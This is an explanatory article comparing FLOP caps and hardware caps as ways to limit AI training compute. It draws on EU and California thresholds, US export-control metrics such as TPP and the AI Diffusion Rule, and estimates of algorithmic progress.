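# FLOP caps and hardware caps: two ways to limit AI training

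## What compute is and why anyone would cap it

FLOP caps and hardware caps are two proposed limits on the computing used for artificial intelligence. A FLOP cap limits how many calculations an AI company or researcher may carry out in a month or a year, while a hardware cap limits how much computing machinery they may own and run. Both proposals are based on the observation that the most capable AI systems have so far come from developers with very large amounts of computing power, or "compute".

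### An amount and a speed

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that people use the word "compute" for both the hardware and the amount of calculation it performs on a task. The two caps each limit a different one.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, in the number format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. A large training run might take 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. The article likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

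Multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the amount of compute it performs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the A100, a chip Nvidia released in 2020. Its speed is 312 TFLOP/s, or 312 trillion (3.12 × 10^14) operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and a hundred perform about 1.9 × 10^22.

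The usual yardstick today is a newer Nvidia chip, the H100 of 2022. Its peak speed is about 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 6 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A chip has several peak speeds because halving the number of bits (binary digits) it uses for each number makes its arithmetic coarser but roughly doubles its speed. No real workload reaches the peak, and the fraction it does reach is called the chip's utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of only 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a sister chip with the same peak speed but slower connections.

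The H100 is one of several processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of what AI work consists of. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, also lists Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Because these chips differ so much in speed, analysts often measure a stock of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its performance. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

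### Training, experiments and serving

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. A training run repeatedly exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. For a language model, most of this is "pre-training" on a broad range of text. Developers then do smaller rounds of training, using fine-tuning on examples of a particular task or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

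Training one model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 33,000 H100s running at 35% of their peak speed. At the launch price of $34,000 each, the chips alone would cost more than $1.1 billion.

Even so, the final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of what a developer does with its chips. Before that run, developers also use them for experiments on smaller models, failed runs and generating artificial training data. Denain and Wu put the final runs at 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending in order to list on the stock exchange. These figures cover only three companies, and they measure spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs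 do, so the final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher.

Compute is also used for serving, or inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model gives so many answers that serving can use far more compute over the model's life than training did. Developers also run their own models in-house to automate research and monitor other systems, a use that outsiders rarely see (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

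So a cap has to specify which of these it covers. If it covers only final training runs, it doesn't limit most research spending. If it covers every operation, it also restricts the service customers pay for, unless the limit leaves room for that service.

### Why compute and not something else

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names compute, algorithms and data as three inputs to progress at the frontier. Compute is the most physical of them because tens of thousands of chips need a building and a power supply, whereas a person can carry an idea out of a laboratory in their head or a dataset on a disk.

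AI chips also come from very few places. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading-edge ones. It depends on the Dutch firm ASML for its most complex machines and on three memory makers for the chips' most expensive component. There are also few buyers at the frontier, because computing there costs so much. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

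Heim and Koessler add some practical advantages. A developer can estimate a model's training compute, but not its abilities, before training begins. An outside party such as a cloud provider can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. And since compute costs money, a rule based on it mostly spares universities and small firms.

Capping compute makes sense only if compute affects what models can do. The evidence that it does comes from "scaling laws", measured relationships between training compute and a model's error rate. As compute rises, together with model size and data, the error falls smoothly and fairly predictably. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could barely add or subtract, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.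 They may be right, but for many purposes an answer is either correct or useless, and a regulator setting a limit in advance faces the same uncertainty either way.

Developers have acted as though more compute produces better models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A larger training run is the usual way to get a better model, but not the only one. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put its effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes.

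### Algorithmic progress

The biggest difficulty for any fixed limit is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Researchers find better model designs, training procedures and data, so later models match earlier ones with fewer operations. This is called algorithmic progress, and it is commonly expressed as "effective compute", the compute actually used multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods have become ten times as efficient since some reference year, a run of 10^24 FLOP does what would have taken 10^25 FLOP then.

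How fast this happens is uncertain. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, says the compute needed for a fixed performance falls about threefold a year, a figure taken from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of about sixfold to just under twofold.

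Ho has since moved his own estimate up. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, his best guess is about tenfold a year once the later stages of training count too, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He calls the evidence shoddy and allows that his answer might shift with what he had for breakfast. Other methods give other numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of 3.2-fold a year, which comes from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the compute needed to match an ability that some earlier model already had. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, where Barnett works.)

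The spread greatly affects how long a limit keeps an ability out of reach. If an ability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the limit is 10^24, a hundred times lower, then threefold yearly efficiency gains bring it under the limit in a little over four years. Tenfold gains take two years, and fiftyfold gains about 14 months.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which is the basis of today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and quantity of data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds generally, a developer limited to a small scale would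 not get the full gain, and a cap would hold back progress more than the raw numbers imply. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23, which Ho reasonably calls heroic.

### Thresholds are not caps

Governments already write training thresholds into law. A threshold is a number of operations for one model. Unlike a cap, crossing it under current law mostly brings duties, and the developer may still train the model.

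The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept that threshold, according to the text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The amendments give the EU's AI Office the power to demand information from providers of such models and to fine them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide.

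Even so, the 10^25 threshold is becoming outdated. The Act requires the Commission to revise it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. About 30 publicly available models had passed the threshold by April 2025, and Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 to have passed it by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower such a threshold, because better algorithms allow more capable models to stay below it, and reasons to raise it, because cheaper computing lets increasingly small developers exceed it.

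California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its line at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The law's first duties took effect on 1 January 2026, and National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) was advising companies in July to check whether they fall under it. (SB 27, a California bill of December 2026, would go further and limit the share of a developer's computing that goes to making AI more capable.)

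An earlier American rule used both kinds of unit. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, on computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever their owners used them for. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

Heim and Koessler think a threshold should work only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause, so they would not use compute alone to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. A cap relies on this crude measure even more, because it forbids whatever exceeds the limit without further examination. The case for accepting that is strongest for someone who wants to slow the whole field down and so cares less about judging each model correctly. Barnett, who reasons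 this way, argues that a cap would directly prevent some dangerous systems and might also delay the day when developers can build such systems with less compute than the limit allows.

The names "FLOP cap" and "hardware cap" come from his paper, which he presented at a machine-learning workshop in Vancouver in July 2025. He defines a FLOP cap as a limit on the total operations that an actor, such as a researcher or an AI developer, can use in a given period. A hardware cap limits the hardware that an actor may own and use, which a regulator could measure by the combined TFLOP/s of the actor's AI-specific chips. He concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

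## FLOP caps: limiting the total operations an actor may use

A FLOP cap specifies an actor, the operations that count, a time period and the maximum number of operations allowed. If any of these is missing, nobody can tell whether an actor has broken the cap.

Barnett gives the example of 10^21 FLOP a month, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. A single H100 running at 39% of its peak speed would perform that many operations in 30 days. At that rate, an actor would need more than 800 years to reach the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's extra duties begin. Read literally, Barnett's definition covers every operation an actor performs, but the caption to one of his charts describes the cap as a limit on "training runs", which is much narrower.

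The period a FLOP cap covers matters as much as the number of operations it allows. A budget of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP a year has the same average as 10^21 FLOP a month, but a researcher could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in a few weeks under the yearly budget, while the same run would take ten months under the monthly one.

### How a cap differs from a training threshold

A training threshold applies to each model separately. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and a developer trains ten models with 10^23 FLOP each. No model reaches the threshold, so the developer could train a hundred more like them. Under a FLOP cap of 10^24 a year, those ten runs would use the whole budget, and the developer would have to stop training until the next year.

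A threshold can be stricter than a yearly cap. A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold however long it takes, because the threshold counts all the operations used to train a model. Under the yearly cap, the developer could train the same model over three budget years, saving its progress each time the budget ran out. Few companies would wait that long for a model that would be outdated by the time it was finished. Still, a yearly cap alone doesn't limit the total operations used to train a model, so a government that wants such a limit also needs a threshold.

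The EU's per-model count leaves out smaller experimental runs. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run. Before that run, the provider estimates the total number of operations, and it then adds those used for any further development, even after release. Smaller experimental runs happen before the lifecycle begins, so a laboratory could do thousands of them without bringing any model closer to 10^25 operations.

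Proposed treaties don't contain FLOP caps in this sense either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Where these set a number, it applies to the operations for training or post-training a model, or to the speed of hardware. None limits the total operations each actor may use over a period. The FLOP cap is still mostly an idea from one short workshop paper, and anyone drafting a real one would have to adapt the details from rules written for other purposes.

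### Who the actor is

If each actor has its own FLOP budget, an actor can increase its total by splitting into several. For example, a company with a budget of 10^24 FLOP would have 10^25 FLOP in total if it could set up nine subsidiaries, each with the same budget.

California's SB 53 deals with a similar problem. The act defines an affiliate as a parent, a subsidiary or a sister company under the same control (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer faces the heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. However, the act pools only revenue and applies its compute threshold to each model separately. A FLOP cap would need to pool the affiliates' operations.

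Older branches of law offer more tools for this. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to courts that "pierce the veil" of a shell company to reach its owners, labour law that treats closely integrated firms as one employer, and banking regulators' tests for common control. They expect such tools to work even better in AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a sham subsidiary would be obvious. That seems right for a rule that covers five or ten large companies, but it is much less convincing at Barnett's 10^21 FLOP a month, where someone would have to check every research group with a couple of H100s.

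A cloud customer that rents chips is a simpler case. The cloud company owns the hardware, but the customer decides what to run on it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships, so rented compute would count against the customer. They wrote this rule for thresholds, but a cap needs it too. If the operations counted against the owner of the chips, cloud companies would use up their budgets on their customers' work, and a developer that owned no chips would face no limit.

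Counting operations is harder when the customer buys answers from another company's model instead of chip time. Casper et al. would count these purchases too, using an estimate where the buyer can't see how many operations the seller performed. The regulator would then have to decide whether the same operations also count against the seller. Counting them twice would penalise companies for buying a service instead of running it in-house.

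A FLOP cap also needs a rule for start-ups that do research for larger developers. If firm B develops a model for firm A, and A puts it on the European market, the Commission treats A as the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. This works for a commissioned model, but much research produces a technique or a dataset that nobody puts on the market. A cap would therefore do better to look at who paid for the work or has a right to the results.

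Looser arrangements are harder to deal with. A start-up might do the research under its own cap and only later sell the result, or itself, to the large developer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, worry about this kind of outsourcing under the California bill. Open models create a similar gap. Casper and colleagues would not count resources that others have released for free against a developer's cap, although they suggest an exception for anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so. One firm could therefore use its whole cap to train a base model and release it, a second firm could use its own cap to improve that model, and so on. If the firms have no agreement with each other, this is ordinary open research, and no test of common control would catch it.

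For a university consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator or the consortium itself as the provider. Using this rule to assign FLOP budgets would be risky, because five universities can form 26 different consortia of two or more members, and each consortium would get a new budget. It seems better to count the operations each university contributes against its own budget. The five could still pool their budgets for a project five times as large as any could manage alone, which a government might allow for universities but not for rival companies.

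No rule handles mergers in the middle of a budget period neatly. Suppose two firms each have 10^24 FLOP a year, and by the end of June one has used 9 × 10^23 and the other 10^23. If the merged firm keeps both budgets, it has 10^24 left, nearly all of it from the second firm. Developers short of budget would then have a reason to buy companies that barely use theirs. If the merged firm gets only one budget, it has already used it up and can't do any more counted work until January, a harsh penalty for a merger that may have had nothing to do with AI research. A reasonable compromise would be to let the firm keep both budgets until the period ends and give it one from then on. If budgets were monthly, the advantage of buying a firm for its unused budget would disappear within weeks.

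### Regulating developers or models

These problems come from attaching a limit to a company. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan still think regulating companies is better than regulating models, though they don't propose a cap. Under their sample wording, a developer would be regulated if it spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The regulation could range from disclosure to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants.

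One objection to model-based rules is that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which got better results by using reinforcement learning and spending longer on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took less than the 10^26-operation threshold in a vetoed California bill.

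They also list some awkward questions about what to count. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated part count twice? If a model keeps learning from its users after release, does all of its work count as training? If a model above the threshold discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design for a new model below the threshold, should the new model count as above it?

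If a FLOP cap counts every operation, it is easy to decide what counts toward it. Any repeated part of a training run counts because the chips performed those operations. Learning after release also counts, whatever it is called. Nobody has to trace a new model's ancestry, since the operations that produced its better design were counted toward the developer's cap when they ran. These questions become difficult again if the cap exempts some kinds of operation, as nearly any workable cap would.

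Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), had taken the other side three months earlier in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a draft report for California's governor. They prefer compute thresholds to developer-level ones "at present", as long as lawmakers combine them with other measures. A good threshold, they argue, is clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk, and compute meets those criteria best. They think the special problems of the most advanced models come from the models themselves, not from the companies behind them, which vary considerably. They accept that models do better when they work for longer on a question, but say the model with more training still tends to do better when both have equal time. They also think doubts about how to count compute rarely matter much, because models' training compute typically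 differs by factors of ten.

A FLOP cap combines the two approaches, since it applies to developers but measures compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the stronger argument about the target, because a limit on a company's whole research effort can't attach to a single model. LawAI's point about clarity holds for thresholds but not for caps. Most models fall well above or below a threshold, whereas a developer under a cap will probably use its whole budget. A counting rule that leaves out a sixth of its operations would let it do 20% more work. Heim and Koessler could say in 2024 that the exact method of measuring training compute was not critical, because the total was growing about fourfold a year, but the method becomes critical under a cap that stops this growth.

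### Which operations count

The narrowest cap would count only pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended this for thresholds, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training and because many developers repeatedly fine-tune the same model.

Reasoning training has since weakened that case. It is a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps, often using reinforcement learning. In a 2025 analysis with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with o1 at its highest effort setting. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was GPT-4o plus reasoning training that took less than 10% of the original pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think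 for longer. Epoch AI judges that the same amount of extra pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

A cap on pre-training alone would limit the size of base models but leave the improvements that need the least compute unrestricted. Developers would move their chips to reinforcement learning, as they were already doing without a cap. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than compute for pre-training.

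Counting all training only partly closes that gap. An operation used for reasoning training counts the same toward the cap as one used for pre-training, even if it improves the model far more, so a developer would look for the mix that improved its model the most. A regulator could in principle give more weight to the more productive operations, but nobody knows the right weights. Epoch AI says that researchers still poorly understand how the different uses of compute contribute to a model's abilities.

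If a cap left out the compute used to generate artificial, or "synthetic", training data, developers could move part of the work of training into preparing the data. Generating synthetic text with GPT-4o for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, although this is an extreme case. Reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, also take a lot of compute to build and run, and the usual counts leave them out.

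Distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", is often the largest source of hidden compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists distillation among the techniques that could let developers make more capable models while staying under a threshold. To address this, the EU adds the teacher's compute to the student's, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains.

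A FLOP cap can't do the same without becoming a different kind of limit. It counts the operations used to train a teacher model only in the period when the developer trains it. If a developer finished a model before the cap began, it can therefore use that model as a teacher for as long as it stays useful, without the model's training ever counting against the cap. Established companies would start with a stock of such models, while a new entrant would have to use its allowed operations to train one, unless it could find a good enough open model.

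Whether experiments count makes an even bigger difference. If final training runs use about a tenth of a developer's research operations, which was their share of OpenAI's spending, a cap of 10^25 FLOP on all research is about as tight as a cap of 10^24 on final runs alone. A cap meant to slow algorithmic progress, as Barnett wants, has to count experiments because researchers use them to find better methods. It also has to count failed experiments. Otherwise, a developer could learn what it needed from a run and then declare it a failure so that it didn't count.

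The case for exempting safety work is stronger. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests or testing it for threats to national security. Without an exemption, every operation used for safety testing is one less for improving the model, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to test less. But an exemption also gives developers an incentive to label ordinary research as safety research. Casper and colleagues suggest requiring a written justification that an auditor can check. That would help with clear cases, but much safety research also makes models more useful.

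Finally, whoever sets the cap must decide whether it counts serving, the computation used to run models for users. If it does, the cap also limits the size of the business, and a popular product could leave a company's researchers with no operations to use. If it doesn't, the cap targets research more closely but doesn't limit the gains from letting a model think for longer or use tools. The developer could also use its own models for AI research and call that serving.

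Counting a developer's internal use of its models but not its service to outside customers would avoid the worst problems of both approaches. According to Lifland and colleagues, the research compute that SB 27 limits similarly includes running AI agents as well as training and experiments. Such a cap would still leave out a start-up that pays to use a developer's model for AI research, because the start-up is an outside customer, even though its results may end up back with the developer.

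## Hardware caps: limiting the AI chips an actor may own

Under a hardware cap, nobody has to sort training from experiments or serving, because a chip counts toward the limit whatever it is doing. To check a company, a regulator takes each type of AI-specific chip that the company owns and uses, multiplies the number of chips by that type's peak FLOP/s, and adds up the results:

n₁ × p₁ + n₂ × p₂ + … ≤ C

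Here n₁ is the number of chips of one type, p₁ is the peak speed of each, and C is the cap.

Barnett gives the example of a 5,000 TFLOP/s cap, which allows five H100s at 989 TFLOP/s each (4,945 in total) or 16 A100s at 312 each (4,992 in total). An actor could also own three H100s and six A100s, for a total of 4,839. The cap has no budget period, so the actor may run the chips continuously for as long as they last.

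The arithmetic is easy, but a regulator also has to decide which of a chip's several peak speeds to use, which chips are AI-specific, and which company's cap the chips count toward when one company owns them and another runs them.

### Choosing a measure of speed

Barnett's figures are for 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 reaches about 1,979 TFLOP/s, so the same cap would allow only two. Nvidia also advertises speeds with "sparsity", a feature that skips some multiplications by zero, which doubles the figure again. A law that set a cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s without specifying the precision or whether sparsity counts could therefore allow five H100s, two or one.

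US export rules get round most of this with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses it to decide which chips need a licence. The formula comes from the technical notes to the control list's entry for AI chips, which BIS rewrote in October 2023 in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

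TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count that as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the TFLOP/s figure they advertise, without sparsity. For an H100, TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824, in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, in 8-bit arithmetic, which is almost the same. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* (2025) quotes 15,832 as an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, and Barnett's cap would be 80,000.

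This works as long as halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. Suppose a chip runs at 1,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 6,000 in 4-bit. Its TPP is 16,000 by the first figure and 24,000 by the second, and BIS uses the higher one. If a developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic, each chip would then use up 50% more of its cap because of 4-bit speed the developer can't use.

Neither TFLOP/s nor TPP measures memory. A language model's chips have to read its parameters from memory to produce each word or part of a word, and their arithmetic circuits are often idle until the parameters arrive. A chip's bandwidth, the speed at which it reads its memory, can therefore matter more than its peak speed. Of Barnett's two options, 16 A100s in the 80-gigabyte version have about twice the total bandwidth of five H100s and more than three times the memory. The bandwidth gap is larger with the H20, which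 Nvidia designed to stay under the American limits for China. It runs at only 148 TFLOP/s but has more bandwidth than an H100. Barnett's cap would allow 33 of them, with nearly eight times the bandwidth of five H100s.

Links between chips matter too, because a large model must be spread over many chips that constantly exchange results. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that combines FLOP/s with memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. An actor that kept its total FLOP/s constant, but whose chips matched the overall mix, would have gained about 77% more capacity for running agents. A hardware cap in FLOP/s therefore limits pre-training better than it limits running trained models, because arithmetic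 is more often the bottleneck in pre-training.

Regulators could limit bandwidth as well. For exports to China, BIS reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and otherwise presumes it will refuse, according to the June 2026 text of *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the online federal code. A hardware cap could similarly set separate limits on an actor's total speed and total bandwidth. That seems better than a single index combining the two, because developers would keep arguing over how to weight them.

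### Which chips are AI-specific

A hardware cap that counted chips of any speed would cover ordinary offices. Microsoft's Copilot+ laptops each have an AI processor that performs at least 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If two 8-bit operations count as one 16-bit operation, 250 of these laptops would reach Barnett's cap.

A hardware cap could use the thresholds in the export rules to decide which chips count. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, slightly below that of an A100. It also applied to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. The density test covers small, fast chips that a buyer could use in place of one large chip. These thresholds exclude laptops and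 nearly all general-purpose processors, though some server processors now include circuits for AI arithmetic and are getting closer to the thresholds.

Hardware caps can also cover gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a theoretical peak 16-bit speed of about 330 TFLOP/s, slightly more than an A100, although it has much less memory and no fast links to other cards. An animation studio with a hundred of them would exceed Barnett's cap more than six times over, even if it never trained a model. BIS gives some fast chips easier terms if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. That makes sense for exports of single cards, but how a card is marketed doesn't determine what a buyer does with a thousand of them. A cap would be safer if it counted fast gaming cards and let studios apply for an exemption.

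In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope that consumer computers, such as gaming PCs, could stay outside any monitoring unless advanced models have already spread widely or dangerous work needs very little compute. They rate the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer hardware as "low" in readiness, their label for measures that lack working prototypes.

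For inference chips, which are built only for running models, a separate, higher cap looks safer than an exemption. An exemption would let a developer serve customers freely while the cap held back its training, and Barnett and colleagues list hardware that can't train efficiently among the tools a government might want. But the developer could also use the exempt chips for research, by running in-house research agents or generating the enormous numbers of answers that models learn from in reinforcement learning.

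### Owning, renting and using

Read literally, Barnett's phrase "own and use" leaves a gap. A developer that rents all its chips and a cloud company that rents out all its chips would both escape the cap, because neither owns the chips it uses. Changing "and" to "or" would close the gap but limit every cloud company to five H100s. As with a FLOP cap, a more workable rule would count rented chips against the customer and let licensed cloud companies own more, as long as they keep every customer under its cap.

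The Diffusion Rule mostly counted chips against their owner. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that whoever owned the chips in a data centre should apply for approval. If another company operated them, it needed approval too. For smaller orders, BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let an owner from the United States or a listed ally count the chips toward the operator's limit instead of its own.

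Limits on ownership alone are easy to avoid by renting. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its restrictions, according to its press release (BIS, 2026). Under the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s, to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their holder later starts using them this way. The threshold applies to what a data centre provides, so it alone wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. A hardware cap would have to add up the customer's rentals across all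 of them.

The fairest way to count rented chips is by the largest number a customer has at any one time. A monthly average would effectively be a FLOP cap, because it would limit total chip time and let a customer under Barnett's cap rent 150 H100s for one day a month.

Borrowed chips should count toward both the lender's and the borrower's caps. If they counted only toward the borrower's cap, a laboratory could lend out its five H100s, buy five more and take the first five back whenever it needed them. Idle chips should count as well, since their owner can switch them on in minutes. The Diffusion Rule did let manufacturers store chips in warehouses without using up a country's allowance, but the manufacturers had to account for the chips at each site and update their records at least every six months.

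BIS said that chips would stop counting toward an owner's total after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". This is right for chips that have burned out, but exempting lost chips gives owners an incentive to sell chips secretly, report them missing and buy replacements. A stricter rule would keep missing chips on the owner's total until someone found them or used registries and inspections to prove that they no longer worked.

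### Caps on owners, clusters and countries

Barnett's cap applies to each owner and counts its chips across all its buildings. A cluster cap limits how many chips anyone may connect together, but an owner may have as many separate clusters as it can afford. MIRI's draft treaty sets its threshold at 16 H100s. A cluster cap makes very large training runs difficult, but a developer could still run hundreds of small experiments at once. It also needs a definition of "connected". The November 2026 rule treats data centres as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole, which could plausibly describe much of a large cloud company's business.

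A country cap limits the total chips held by everyone in a country. One company could take the whole allowance, and somebody has to decide who gets the chips. The Diffusion Rule is the real-world example, though it also limited individual owners. It divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, faced few restrictions, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained almost entirely cut off. The caps applied to everyone else, including India, Israel and Poland. The H100 figures below use CSET's TPP of 15,832.

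| Limit in the final rule | TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, per calendar year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One country that gave security assurances, at most | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
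| The same company, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 269,900 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

Under the ordinary country cap, a whole country could get only about 3% as much computing power over three years as Colossus 2 has today. The draft that Transformer described in January 2025 would have allowed 507 million TPP in 2025, rising to 1,020 million by 2027, so the final version was looser at first and stricter by 2027.

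It also had many loopholes. Chips for approved companies didn't count toward the country's total, and several such companies could operate in one country. Each could have enough hardware for a cluster that BIS thought would be about a year behind the largest ones used for training. Small orders didn't count either, because BIS added up only the chips it had licensed. Thirty buyers that each bought their limit of 1,700 H100s in a single year would together have received more than the country's three-year allowance. BIS presumably accepted this because its main concern was large clusters, and 30 unconnected buyers can't easily train one frontier model. Such a cap would have been a weak way to slow research across a whole country.

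BIS described the country cap as a limit on the "installed base", meaning the chips in place rather than new deliveries. But it planned to count only the TPP it had licensed since the start of 2025, so a country with 20,000 chips from before then would start from zero, just like a country with none.

The rule also limited where companies could put their hardware. An approved company from the United States or a listed ally could keep at most 25% of its AI computing power outside those countries, and at most 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. BIS counted the chips of parents and subsidiaries in these percentages, so a company couldn't meet the limits by moving hardware to a sister firm.

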